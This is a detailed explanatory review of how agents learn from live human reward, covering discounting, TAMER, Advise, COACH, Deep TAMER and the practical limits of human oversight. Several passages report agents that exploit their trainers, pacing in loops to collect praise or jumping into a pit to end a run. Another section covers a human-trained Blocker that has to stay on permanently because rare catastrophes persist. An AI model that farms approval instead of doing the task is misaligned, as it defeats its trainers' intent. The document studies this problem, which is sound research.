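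Some trainers seem to have noticed that praise was not working. All trainers with a γ = 0 agent gave mostly rewards, while most with γ at 0.99 or 1 gave mostly punishments. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group reported that the robot responded only to the punishment key. Giving mostly punishments was often not enough, because half of the trainers who did so still left a positive cycle in the grid. At each discount factor, every agent that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than any agent that did.

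Punishing every step would remove all the cycles, since the agent would look for the quickest way to end the run. But this works only if reaching the goal is the only way to end it. If a pit also ends the run and is closer than the goal, an agent that loses a point at every step scores highest by jumping in.

### The price of looking one step ahead

With γ = 0, the agent only has to predict the trainer's next press for each action and pick the action with the highest prediction. This is supervised learning, which is much easier than planning. But the trainer must then "micromanage" the agent, as Knox and Stone put it.

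As with the coded reward, a single press at the goal gives a γ = 0 agent no guidance in cells 1 to 3. A trainer can approve a far-sighted agent only at the goal and leave it to find the way, but a short-sighted agent needs approval for every step. A model that generalises between similar situations reduces the trainer's work, but it still learns which actions the trainer likes and not what those actions are meant to achieve.

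The difference matters when something changes, such as when an obstacle blocks the usual route. The short-sighted agent then has no basis for choosing between detours unless the trainer has already judged those steps. It also can't discover a shortcut that the trainer doesn't know about.

### Sending the agent back to the start

Knox and Stone also tried removing the agent's reason for avoiding the goal while still having it value long-term reward. The corridor task is episodic, so reaching the goal ends the run and the agent receives no more praise. In a continuing task, reaching the goal sends the agent back to the start, and later rewards still count towards its return.

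In the continuing corridor, an agent that always steps right earns a press at every step. With γ = 0.99, its discounted return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, compared with about 50 for pacing, so the agent does best to keep reaching the goal. The general level of praise also no longer affects which policy is best. If a trainer added 0.5 to the reward at every step, every policy would gain the same 50, whereas in the episodic corridor the policies that last longest would gain most.

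Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment in this form with 107 trainers. Success was now similar at every discount factor below 1, though slightly higher at 0.99. They describe this as the first case of an agent learning successfully from live human reward while taking rewards far in the future into account.

The far-sighted agents had also learned something about the goal itself. Knox and Stone started the successfully trained agents from each of ten cells off the best route. With γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached the water from all ten cells. When an obstacle blocked the route near the water, 9 of those 19 still reached it within 100 steps, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. The comparison from off-route cells is not entirely fair, because agents with different discount factors may have seen different amounts of the grid during training.

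The remedy worked much less well when the agent could not plan for the whole grid. A computer can keep the values of all 30 cells up to date, but larger tasks need algorithms that concentrate on states near the agent. When Knox and Stone tested such a planner at γ = 0.99, the average number of steps before the first arrival rose from 93 to 272. Making the task continuing no longer clearly helped.

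They suspect that praise is again the cause. Every cell starts with a value of 0, and praise raises the values of the cells around the agent, so familiar places look better than unexplored ones. The agent stays near them and rarely gets close to the water, so the trainer has little chance to reward the steps that lead there. In Mountain Car, the continuing version did better than the episodic one at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, but performance was still especially poor above 0.9.

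Knox and Stone also added a pit near the start of the grid. The agent that planned for the whole grid again did far better in the continuing version than in the episodic one. In the episodic version it did worse than the weaker planner, probably because it was better at finding the cycles. A more capable agent can therefore be less useful when approval is the wrong thing to maximise. They advised using low discount factors in practical applications and leaving far-sighted learning from human reward to further research.

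### Approval as a message

Discounting avoids the cycles but doesn't explain why people create them. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) compares two hypotheses. If people use feedback as reinforcement, they set out rewards that the learner will want to collect, arranged so that collecting them produces the right behaviour. If they use it as communication, a reward is a sign that the action was correct. A parent who gives a toddler a sweet for using the toilet may be offering a reason to do it again or saying "yes, that's what the toilet is for".

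A learner of the first kind maximises its return, like the agents above. A learner of the second kind tries to work out the teacher's target policy, π*. It gives every possible policy a probability and updates these after each piece of feedback by Bayes' rule:

P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

Here fᵢ is the feedback for action aᵢ in state sᵢ. In the version that Ho and colleagues programmed, a reward of +1 is about seven times as likely after a correct action as after an incorrect one. If this learner is in cell 3 of the corridor and starts with equal probabilities for left and right, one "good" for stepping right raises its probability that right is correct to 88%, and a second raises it to 98%. More laps would only add evidence for the same conclusion, so the learner gains nothing by pacing.

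The experiments used a three-by-three grid in which a dog starts in the bottom left corner and must reach a house in the top right. The correct four-step path runs up the left side and along the top. The other four tiles are a garden that the dog must stay out of. Suppose the teacher rewards each correct step, punishes each step in the garden and rewards the dog for leaving it. The dog can then walk up, up, right, down, down and left, returning to the start with four rewards and two punishments. A learner that interprets feedback as a message would go to the house, while one that maximises reward would keep circling. A teacher who wanted to reinforce behaviour should therefore avoid creating such loops, or remove them once the dog began to exploit them.

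In the first set of experiments, 39 people each watched 24 dogs take a single step and responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1), through scolding, nothing and praise, to treats (+1). Of the 39, 36 produced at least one positive reward cycle. Ho and colleagues also asked them what a dog would prefer, and 35 of the 39 thought it would choose two scoldings followed by four praises over nothing at all. Most of the teachers had therefore created loops that, by their own account, a dog would enjoy. A follow-up with 80 people compared purely physical feedback, such as shocks and biscuits, with spoken feedback. Cycles appeared in 36 of 40 cases with the physical scale and 35 of 40 with the spoken one.

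Of the 39 teachers, 15 rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even one leading away from the house. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier analysis of the same data by Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), found only one participant whose feedback suited a learner that maximises reward.

Teachers who praise every step on the path are a harder problem than the lenient trainer in the corridor. If steps in both directions earn +1, an agent with γ = 0 has no reason to prefer either direction. Sending the agent back to the start doesn't help, because every policy earns the same reward.

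The second set of experiments tested whether teachers would withdraw rewards as the dog improved. In one, 37 people taught a single dog over eight simulated days, unaware that it was following a script. The dog improved until it performed perfectly, then walked the loop on the last day. The loop still earned an average of +0.67, and 24 of the 37 teachers gave it a net positive reward. In the other experiment, 41 people saw seven perfect days before the dog walked the loop, and the average was only +0.19, which was not reliably above zero.

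The gradual withdrawal of rewards is the weakest part of the case for communication, because people might also wean a trained animal off treats this way. Ho and colleagues reply that teachers who wanted to remove the cycle could easily have made it a clear loss. Instead, the teachers kept rewarding the correct steps, though less than at first.

### Teachers whose learners exploit them

In the third set, Ho and colleagues ran three experiments in which the learners responded to feedback. Each experiment had 180 people, and each person taught a learner that used one of six assigned algorithms. Four of the algorithms maximised reward, and two treated feedback as a message. The teachers had ten simulated days of up to ten steps each. One experiment used dogs that made a random move 20% of the time, and another used dogs that always followed what they had learned. The third experiment used a simulated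 four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

Teachers in all conditions got their learners to stay on the path, but those whose learners interpreted feedback as a message were much more likely to teach the whole task. Learners that maximised reward tended to walk back and forth collecting praise instead of finishing the task.

The teachers did not cut their rewards in response. In the experiment with randomly exploring dogs, reward maximisers received as much for correct steps along the way as the other learners. Reward maximisers that could plan ahead, and so exploit the teacher best, received slightly more than those that learned by habit. When the dogs did not explore, teachers gave reward maximisers somewhat larger rewards for the later steps on the path. With the child, rewards did not detectably differ.

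Ho and colleagues also simulated a teacher who rewarded arrival at the house highly and punished steps into the garden or back along the path. All six algorithms learned the task from this teacher, so even the reward maximisers could learn it within the short training period if the feedback was suitable.

Knox and Stone's trainers did turn to punishment when their agents looked far ahead, so the two studies differ on how readily people adapt, though both found that people seldom adapt enough. Both used small grids and online participants, and feedback was the only reward for the learners in the dog experiments. A real dog would get tired of walking in circles, and even a small penalty for each step could break a weak cycle. Ho and colleagues also accept that people may mix the two uses of feedback, since a treat is a natural sign for "correct" partly because it is pleasant.

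In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) give an everyday reason to think people also learn from feedback as a message. A student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences may keep writing them after the mentor stops reading the student's work. If praise were only a reward, the habit should fade once the praise stopped. They argue that feedback works best as information about an action's value, which already includes the action's later consequences.

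If feedback already includes the future reward an action leads to, adding it up as reward counts the future more than once. Suppose that the trainer in the episodic corridor, with γ = 0.9, reports the exact value of each step to the right: 0.73, 0.81, 0.90 and 1.00. An agent that treats these values as rewards discounts each to 0.73 and adds them up to 2.92, although the task is worth only 0.73. It counts the single reward at the goal once for each of the four steps, and an agent that paces back and forth can keep counting it indefinitely.

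## How do algorithms designed for human feedback interpret it?

Algorithms differ in how they interpret a trainer pressing "good" after the agent steps right in cell 3 of the corridor. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) treats the press as an example of what the trainer approves of, and learns to predict that approval. Advise treats it as a possibly mistaken judgment that stepping right is correct. COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) treats it as a sign that stepping right was better than what the agent usually does there. None of the three sums the presses into a return, so the agent gains nothing by pacing in front of the goal.

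### Predicting approval

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, rely on the trainer to consider an action's later consequences, so the agent looks only one step ahead. It learns a model Ĥ(s, a) of the trainer's feedback and takes the action with the highest prediction:

a = argmaxₐ Ĥ(s, a)

At every time step, a TAMER agent does the following:

1. It adds up any presses since the last step into one number, h.
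2. If h is not 0, it calculates the error, h − Ĥ(s, a), for the action it has just taken, and moves the prediction part of the way towards h.
3. If h is 0, it leaves the model alone, because the trainer may have looked away or finished training.
4. It observes the new state and takes the action with the highest prediction.

Suppose each correction in the corridor closes half the error and all predictions start at 0. The agent happens to step left in cell 3, the trainer presses "bad", and Ĥ(3, left) falls to −0.5. On its next visit, the agent steps right because 0 is now the higher prediction. The trainer presses "good", and Ĥ(3, right) rises to 0.5. The agent didn't need a random step to try the second action, because disapproval of the first was enough.

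In larger tasks, the model has to generalise. For Tetris, Knox and Stone used a weighted sum of board features, so praise for one placement also raised the predictions for similar placements.

### Credit for a late press

In Tetris, the agent made less than one move per second, so it was clear which move a trainer's feedback referred to. But in Mountain Car, the simulated car chose an action about every 0.15 seconds, so it had taken several more actions by the time a trainer reacted.

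TAMER handles this by spreading each press over recent actions. The designer chooses a probability density f for the trainer's delay. The credit for a step that began t₁ seconds before the press and ended t₂ seconds before it is the probability that the delay falls between the two:

c = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = t₂ to x = t₁

For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed that any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely. A single press then gives this credit to the last four actions:

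| Time before the press | Credit |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 s | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.25 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.375 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.375 |

The model's prediction for the press is the credit-weighted average of its predictions for these actions, and each action receives a share of the correction. If the car changed direction 0.3 seconds before the press, some credit goes to the wrong direction. Over many presses, these mistakes partly cancel out if the assumed delays are roughly right.

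### An early lead over coded reward

Nineteen people each trained a car for three runs of 20 episodes, with the first run as practice. Knox and Stone compared these cars with agents that learned from a coded reward of −1 per step. The agents used Sarsa, which is similar to Q-learning but updates each entry using the next action the agent takes instead of the best one. Knox and Stone tuned one version to do well over the first 3 episodes and another over 20.

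On average, the human-trained cars outperformed the 3-episode version throughout. They also outperformed the 20-episode version for the first five episodes, then performed about the same. The five best trainers' cars outperformed both versions throughout, while the five worst trainers' cars ended somewhat behind the 20-episode version. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

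In Tetris, the human-trained agents had a larger early lead and a larger later deficit. Agents trained by nine people cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, saying they could not make the agent any better. A genetic algorithm, which tests whole policies and keeps the best, had learned almost nothing after 500 games but eventually cleared more than 580,000 lines.

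Knox and Stone later concluded that agents learning from coded reward often perform better in the long run. The Mountain Car curves are weaker evidence for this, because they show Sarsa only catching up with the human-trained agents within 20 episodes, not overtaking them. The curves also leave out the preparation on both sides. Knox and Stone tuned the Sarsa agents over fifty or more rounds before the comparison, and the trainers had their practice run.

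### Deep TAMER and the bowling game

A weighted sum of features works when someone has chosen good features, but not on raw screen images, where the same object can appear in thousands of positions. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network and tested the result on the Atari game Bowling.

It is difficult to train a network's many parameters with the little feedback a trainer gives. Warnell and colleagues therefore first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on screens from random play, before involving a trainer. It reduced the 51,200 pixel values of two successive screens to 100 numbers. They then froze the compressing half, so the trainer's feedback only had to adjust a small network on top of it.

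They also stored every press with the actions it might refer to. Trainers pressed a button about once every 25 time steps. The agent learned from each press immediately and also trained on a sample of stored presses every 10 steps.

Deep TAMER also changed how the model learns from a late press. If two actions each have half the credit for a press of +1, the original TAMER measures no error when their predictions average 1, even if one is 2 and the other 0. Deep TAMER moves each prediction towards 1 separately and uses credit only to weight each prediction's error.

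The assumed delay also had to be much longer, with a window reaching back 4 seconds, because trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, usually 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. In a small comparison, agents with this window did better than agents with the distribution suggested by earlier work, which was concentrated on short delays. The right delay therefore depends on when the trainer can see a result, as well as on reaction time.

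Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes. Every agent at least matched its trainer's score, and six of the nine beat it. On average, the agents passed their trainers after 7 minutes and a professional game tester after 15. People had failed to train a useful agent with the original TAMER in the same time. Standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms had reached only 35 to 70 points out of 270 after days of training.

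This shows that a person can teach a skill they lack, which is hard to do by demonstration. But Warnell and colleagues tested only Bowling, which suits the method unusually well. Each ball depends on a few decisions, and trainers can see within seconds whether those decisions were good. The trainers' feedback partly reported an outcome that the game also measures, but it came sooner and closer to the actions responsible.

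### Counting votes on the right action

TAMER has no explicit way to represent a trainer who presses the wrong button. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, built their algorithm, Advise, around that possibility. They assume that a trainer knows the right action, but that each label the agent receives is correct only with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for an action, the probability that the action is right is:

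P(right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With a consistency of C = 0.8, the formula gives:

| "Right" minus "wrong" labels | Probability that the action is right |
|---|---|
| −1 | 20% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 94% |
| 3 | 98% |

Three "right" labels and one "wrong" label for an action count the same as two "right" labels. If the designer also assumes that each state has exactly one correct action, "wrong" labels for one action are evidence for the others. In cell 3, two "right" labels for stepping right and one "wrong" label for stepping left give a 98% probability that stepping right is correct.

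Advise is meant to work with an agent that also learns from environment reward. The agent keeps a range of plausible values for each action and uses it to estimate the probability that the action is best. To choose an action, the agent multiplies these probabilities by those from the votes and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose its own experience gives stepping right a 30% chance of being best, while two votes give it 94%. The products are 0.3 × 0.94 for stepping right and 0.7 × 0.06 for the other action, so after rescaling, the agent steps right 87% of the time. Where nobody has voted, each action gets 50% in place of a probability from votes, so the agent relies on its own experience.

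Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, Advise gained 0.77 of the maximum possible reward in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, relative to an agent without a teacher. Adding the labels to the reward gained 0.54 and 0.11. Advise still helped when the teacher labelled every action but was right only 55% of the time. But when the teacher labelled half the actions and was right 80% of the time, a method that used feedback as a bonus when choosing actions did better than Advise in Pac-Man.

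The designer must estimate C. Assuming 0.55 when the true value was 0.8 made the agent ignore most of the teacher's feedback. Assuming 1.0 sped up learning in both games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a poor policy, especially when feedback is rare. With C = 1, a single mistaken "wrong" would rule out an action.

### Votes from real people

The simulated teacher also attached every label to the correct action, so the tests did not cover late feedback. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) replaced the simulated teacher with 26 people, who judged recorded games in which Pac-Man paused after each move. The pauses gave people time to decide but also removed the timing problem that TAMER was built to handle.

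With C set to 0.7, human labels helped agents more than a simulated teacher's labels did. Over 1,000 games of learning, agents averaged 462 points on one board with human labels, 444 with simulated ones and 426 with none. On a second board, the averages were 413, 372 and 354. The simulated teacher knew only one winning strategy and marked moves from other winning strategies as wrong, whereas people could approve of several. A teacher that seems to make no mistakes can therefore be less useful than a person who does, if it assumes that each state has only one right action.

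People gave no label for about 30% of moves, and their instructions affected the quality of the labels they did give. When Cederborg and colleagues told teachers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, the average on the second board fell to 371, about the same as with the simulated teacher. The average was 410 when they told teachers that silence would mean Pac-Man could have done better.

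The formula also treats every label as independent evidence. As Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge, someone who misjudges a move once is likely to misjudge it again. The average chess player who sees only a lost queen will call the winning sacrifice wrong every time. Each repeated label makes the agent more confident, even though the teacher knows no more than before. After three such labels, Advise with C = 0.8 gives the move less than a 2% chance of being right.

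### Comparing an action with current behaviour

TAMER and Advise also assume that feedback on an action does not depend on how the agent has been behaving. But a piano teacher who praises a beginner for playing the right notes unevenly might correct an advanced student for the same performance. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) argue in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that an advantage is a better model of this kind of feedback, because it measures an action against the agent's current policy.

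Suppose three actions in some state have values of 1, 2 and 3, and the rest of the agent's behaviour stays the same. The table gives their advantages as the agent improves:

| The agent's current habit | Worst action | Middle action | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always the worst | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Each equally often | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Almost always the best | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Although the middle action's value is always 2, it earns praise while the agent favours the worst action and blame once the agent favours the best. Praise for the best action also falls from +2 to 0 as the agent adopts it. Professional animal trainers do much the same when they reward rough approximations early on and expect more later.

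COACH puts the trainer's feedback f directly into the policy gradient, in the place of the advantage:

θ ← θ + α f ∇ log πθ(a | s)

For the agent that flips a coin in cell 3, ∇ log πθ is 0.5 for a step right. With a step size of α = 0.2, one "good" from the trainer raises θ by 0.1 and the chance of stepping right from 50% to 52.5%. The agent needs no second network to estimate advantages, because the trainer supplies them. If the trainer gives no feedback, θ stays the same, as it should when the advantage is 0.

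If the feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH follows the same gradient as an agent maximising discounted reward, and should reach a policy that no small change can improve. That guarantee also requires the agent to visit states in the proportions that the gradient formula assumes. A trainer cannot see the agent's policy directly and has to infer it from what the agent does.

### The same step, praised or punished

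To test whether people give feedback this way, MacGlashan and colleagues asked online participants to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a goal quickly without walking through certain cells. A "bad" dog walked straight through them, an "alright" dog avoided them but took an unnecessarily long route, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route.

Each participant watched the dog for three runs and rated every step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats). The dog followed a script. In the first two runs its behaviour was bad, alright or good, depending on the group. In the third run every dog was alright, so all participants judged the same first step:

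| Behaviour in the first two runs | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. Tiredness could explain why trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback as an agent improved, but it cannot easily explain a change from praise to punishment for the same step.

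The results refute the idea that feedback depends only on the action, but they don't fit an advantage exactly. The dog that had been alright all along did what it always did, so the advantage of its step was 0, yet it received the lowest average feedback. If feedback matched the advantage, the dog that had got worse would have received the lowest. The difference between those two groups was not statistically significant, however. People seem to have compared the step with what they wanted as well as with what they had seen before.

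### A robot that unlearned what it was praised for

MacGlashan and colleagues then used COACH to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot chose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer used a game controller to send feedback of −1, +1 or +4.

COACH dealt with late presses in two ways. It matched each press to the situation six steps earlier, about 0.2 seconds. It also kept an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions in which older ones gradually fade:

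e ← λe + ∇ log πθ(a | s)

The agent multiplied each press by this trace instead of by the latest gradient alone. For presses of −1 and +1, the trace's decay factor λ was 0.95, so an action from a second earlier kept about a fifth of its original weight. For +4, λ was 0.9999, and an action from a minute earlier kept 83%. The trainer could therefore use −1 and +1 to judge the most recent actions and +4 to reward a whole sequence.

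The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. For one of them, the trainer taught it to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and pressed +4. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at this one and at another that combined separately trained parts. TAMER also tended to forget earlier lessons when it learned new ones.

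MacGlashan and colleagues designed a case that shows why. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw the ball and to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. They taught it to stay with many rapid presses, which TAMER added into one large number, and then taught it to drive forward. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it with a single press, it started driving.

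Suppose TAMER's model predicts feedback of 5 for staying and 2 for driving forward. If the trainer then gives staying a single press, which counts as feedback of 1, the prediction for staying moves towards 1. Once it drops below 2, driving forward has the higher predicted feedback. Under COACH, any praise for staying makes staying more likely. A trainer who praises less as the robot improves will therefore undo some of TAMER's learning but not COACH's.

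Knox and Stone had expected trainers to raise their standards over time and advised using models that adapt to recent feedback. In the robot's case, adapting to recent feedback caused the trouble, because the model treated weaker praise as evidence of a worse action. However, the robot experiment was only qualitative, one of the researchers was the trainer, and the constructed case was designed to expose this fault.

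### Reusing old feedback with COACH

The robot trained with COACH relied on image features that the researchers had built by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH to raw images from Minecraft. Like Deep TAMER, Deep COACH starts from a frozen autoencoder and trains a small network on top. It stores sequences of up to ten steps, each ending with feedback from the trainer, and learns from them repeatedly.

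Deep COACH also corrects a weakness in the COACH update. Once an agent takes one of two actions 99.9% of the time, ∇ log πθ for that action is only 0.001, so a press of "bad" moves θ 500 times less than it would if the agent took both actions equally often. Arumugam and colleagues saw the original COACH get stuck repeating one action regardless of feedback, although they suspected a different cause, the mapping from large images to a few actions. Deep COACH adds a strong term that keeps the action probabilities close together, and the agent always takes the most likely action. This makes its behavior consistent while still letting a few presses change which action it takes.

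Two of the researchers trained agents to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room clockwise, slowing the game down to give themselves time to react. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 feedback presses. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block but needed a lot of feedback before its behaviour changed. It stopped frequently on the patrol. Feedback for turning left and turning right could fall within the same credit window, and the agent sometimes got caught switching between the two.

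Deep TAMER and Deep COACH both forgot behaviour they had learned. In some trials Deep TAMER never recovered, while Deep COACH sometimes cut across the middle of the room but usually corrected itself after a few more updates. Arumugam and colleagues traced this forgetting to updates from stored feedback. Such updates fit poorly with the idea behind COACH. If the trainer praised the second-best of the three actions while the agent favoured the worst, Deep COACH keeps replaying that +1 after the agent has learned the best action, when the correct feedback would be −1. Deep COACH adjusts for how likely the agent was to take the action at the time, but it leaves the +1 unchanged.

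Scarce feedback has to be reused many times, but feedback that depends on the agent's behaviour goes out of date as that behaviour changes. An agent may be able to get round this by working out what kind of feedback its trainer is giving. SABL, an algorithm that treats feedback as evidence of the desired policy, already estimates how often a trainer explicitly praises or criticises, so it can also learn from silence. In *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) note that whether algorithms designed for human feedback converged in simulations depended critically on receiving the kind of feedback they assumed. They suggest that an agent could infer the kind of feedback from the trainer's behaviour and adapt during training.

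## Why is continuous human feedback hard to give in complex environments?

TAMER, Advise and COACH interpret a button press differently, but all three need someone to watch the agent and judge what it does. This is easy in a five-cell corridor but harder in a fast game or a long task, where the trainer reacts after the agent has moved on, sees only a fraction of its experience, and may get tired or start to expect more. Trainers also differ from one another, and they can't always tell where the agent is heading.

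### Judging an action that has already passed

A person needs roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to notice something, judge it and press a button. The table shows how many decisions different agents make in that time:

| Time between decisions | Decisions in 0.2 s | Decisions in 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|
| 17 ms (one frame of a video game) | 12 | 48 |
| 33 ms (the robot that learned from COACH) | 6 | 24 |
| 150 ms (the car in Mountain Car) | 1 | 5 |
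| 1 s (a slow game of Tetris) | 0 | 0 |

The delay between an action and a person's feedback varies, so a program can't find the right action by counting back a fixed number of steps. With the COACH robot, a button press could refer to any of about 18 actions.

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) found signs of this problem even at a slower pace. Twenty students taught an agent to play Mountain Car, and at each step the agent waited half a second for a key press. Ten students judged the agent's last action, and the other ten recommended its next one. The recommendations were right about twice as often as the judgements, although everyone had heard the best strategy explained beforehand.

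Bignold and colleagues suspect that late presses were the cause. The best action in Mountain Car rarely changes from one step to the next, so a recommendation to accelerate right is usually still correct one step late. But a late "good" applies to whatever the agent has done since, which may be a bad action because an untrained agent acts almost at random. The wrong recommendations were concentrated in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes, which supports this explanation. Judging each action may also take more thought than following a rule, and the experiment could not separate the two causes.

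### More experience than a person can watch

A classic training run on an Atari game lasts 200 million frames. At 60 frames a second, that is about 926 hours of play, or 116 eight-hour working days. If the agent chooses an action on every fourth frame and a person takes 0.8 seconds to judge each choice, judging the whole run would take about 11,000 hours, or more than five working years. Each Deep TAMER trainer spent 15 minutes on Bowling, which would cover less than 0.03% of such a run.

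A trainer doesn't have to judge everything, because a model can generalise from a few examples, but the trainer may have to wait a long time for the examples that matter. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) worked out how long for a scheme in which a person sees each action the agent proposes and blocks any that would cause a catastrophe. For Pong, they defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle entering a zone near the bottom of the screen. The program records the person's decisions and trains a network, the Blocker, to imitate them, so that the person can eventually stop.

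The time that the person must spend, C, is

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time needed to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations the person gets through for each catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. With an agent this good from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken the person 110 days without a break. This kind of oversight therefore takes more of a person's time as agents improve, because the mistakes the person is waiting for become rarer. For Montezuma's Revenge, Saunders and colleagues estimated that an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall off. Watching all those frames would take a person at least a year.

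The person also couldn't safely stop supervising once the agent seemed to have learned. After the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of trying a forbidden move still varied between one in a billion and three in ten, because it forgot some of its earlier learning as training continued. The Blocker therefore had to stay active permanently. It stopped every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the agent could die in many ways, it reduced deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001 but never to zero.

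Saunders and colleagues had to slow the games down for the person, which is possible in a simulator but not in a task that is fast by nature. Slowing a simulator also slows the agent's learning. One remedy they proposed was to call the person back only when the agent reaches somewhere unfamiliar, such as a new room. *UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews robot systems in which a person can take control during training. The operator of these systems generally still has to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and carry out the correction. The paper proposes giving these jobs to a second learning agent and keeping the person as a safety backstop.

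### Lapses of attention and competing work

In the experiments by Saunders and colleagues, two of the researchers blocked actions themselves, and even they made mistakes. An early version of the Road Runner Blocker allowed 0.002 deaths per frame. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in its 20,000 training frames and trained it again, and the death rate fell to 0.0001.

Outside the laboratory, a trainer would often have other work to do. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, simulated this in a virtual workshop. Participants sorted the contents of crates by colour while a robot delivered and removed the crates. They could also give the robot a thumbs up or down for whether it kept enough distance from others. One group of 23 gave ratings whenever they liked, and a group of 21 received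 a prompt for every third crate. The researchers excluded another four people who finished the session without giving feedback.

The prompts produced more ratings, 9.2 per person compared with 5.2, and participants did not report noticeably more mental effort. But 93% of the prompted ratings were positive, compared with 78% of the unprompted ones. The unprompted ratings also more closely matched people's answers to a later questionnaire about how safe they had felt. Coroiu and colleagues think that people who respond to a prompt judge what has just happened, even if the moment that worried them came earlier.

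The design may have exaggerated the difference. The prompts appeared as the robot completed a delivery, which might have encouraged approval. A safety stop also kept the robot one metre from everyone, so people could reasonably call the distance sufficient even if they disliked it. No robot learned from the ratings, so the experiment shows which ratings better reflected people's feelings, but not which would have trained a better robot.

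### Why feedback dries up

Trainers usually give less feedback as a session goes on. They may be getting tired, or the agent may need less correction. COACH leaves the policy unchanged when the trainer gives no feedback. This is right if the agent is already doing what the trainer wants, but if the trainer is tired, the agent may go on making mistakes that nobody corrects.

People get tired of giving feedback. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of how to adapt assistive robots to their users, participants compared pairs of possible robot behaviours. The researchers stopped them after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. By then the participants had made about 41 comparisons, or one every 44 seconds, and were severely fatigued. One participant's fatigue carried over into the next part of the study. Comparing whole behaviours takes more thought than pressing a button,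 so a live trainer might last longer.

In Bignold and colleagues' study, a session ended when the participant either believed that the agent had learned the task or grew tired of helping, so session length alone cannot show which was the reason. A better test is to make the agent perform worse and see whether feedback increases. *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, by Li, Whiteson and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment that did this. Whenever the trainer gave feedback less often, the agent performed worse by design, and trainers responded with more feedback. They had evidently been able to continue but had seen less reason to. The method has limited practical use because agents trained this way performed worse.

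Li and colleagues tried to keep trainers involved without spoiling the agent's behaviour. In their study, 51 people in three groups taught TAMER agents to play Tetris online over up to seven days. One group saw only the game. Another also saw a bar chart of the lines the agent had cleared in each game. The third saw the game and a chart of the agent's uncertainty, which was high when the current position was unlike any the trainer had already judged.

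Both charts kept people training for longer. Compared with the group that saw only the game, people with the performance chart gave 1.7 times more feedback, and people with the uncertainty chart gave 3.9 times more. But more feedback did not always produce better agents:

| What the trainer saw | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|
| Game only | 927 |
| Game and past performance | 1,242 |
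| Game and uncertainty | 645 |

The differences in lines cleared were not statistically significant. Li and colleagues suggest that people worked on whatever the chart measured. Any press in an unfamiliar position, even a wrong one, lowered the uncertainty bar, so trainers could improve the chart without improving the agent. The number of presses is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent can learn from them.

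### What the trainer cannot see

The uncertainty chart was meant to show people something about the agent that its behaviour did not reveal. Trainers often need such information. A robot that turns away from its target may be lost, or it may be going round an obstacle that the trainer hasn't noticed. If the trainer waits to find out, the feedback will be more accurate but harder to match to the turn.

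Li and colleagues also mention a robot that used its gaze to show what it was uncertain about and what it might do next. People gave it less redundant guidance, but it did not learn any better.

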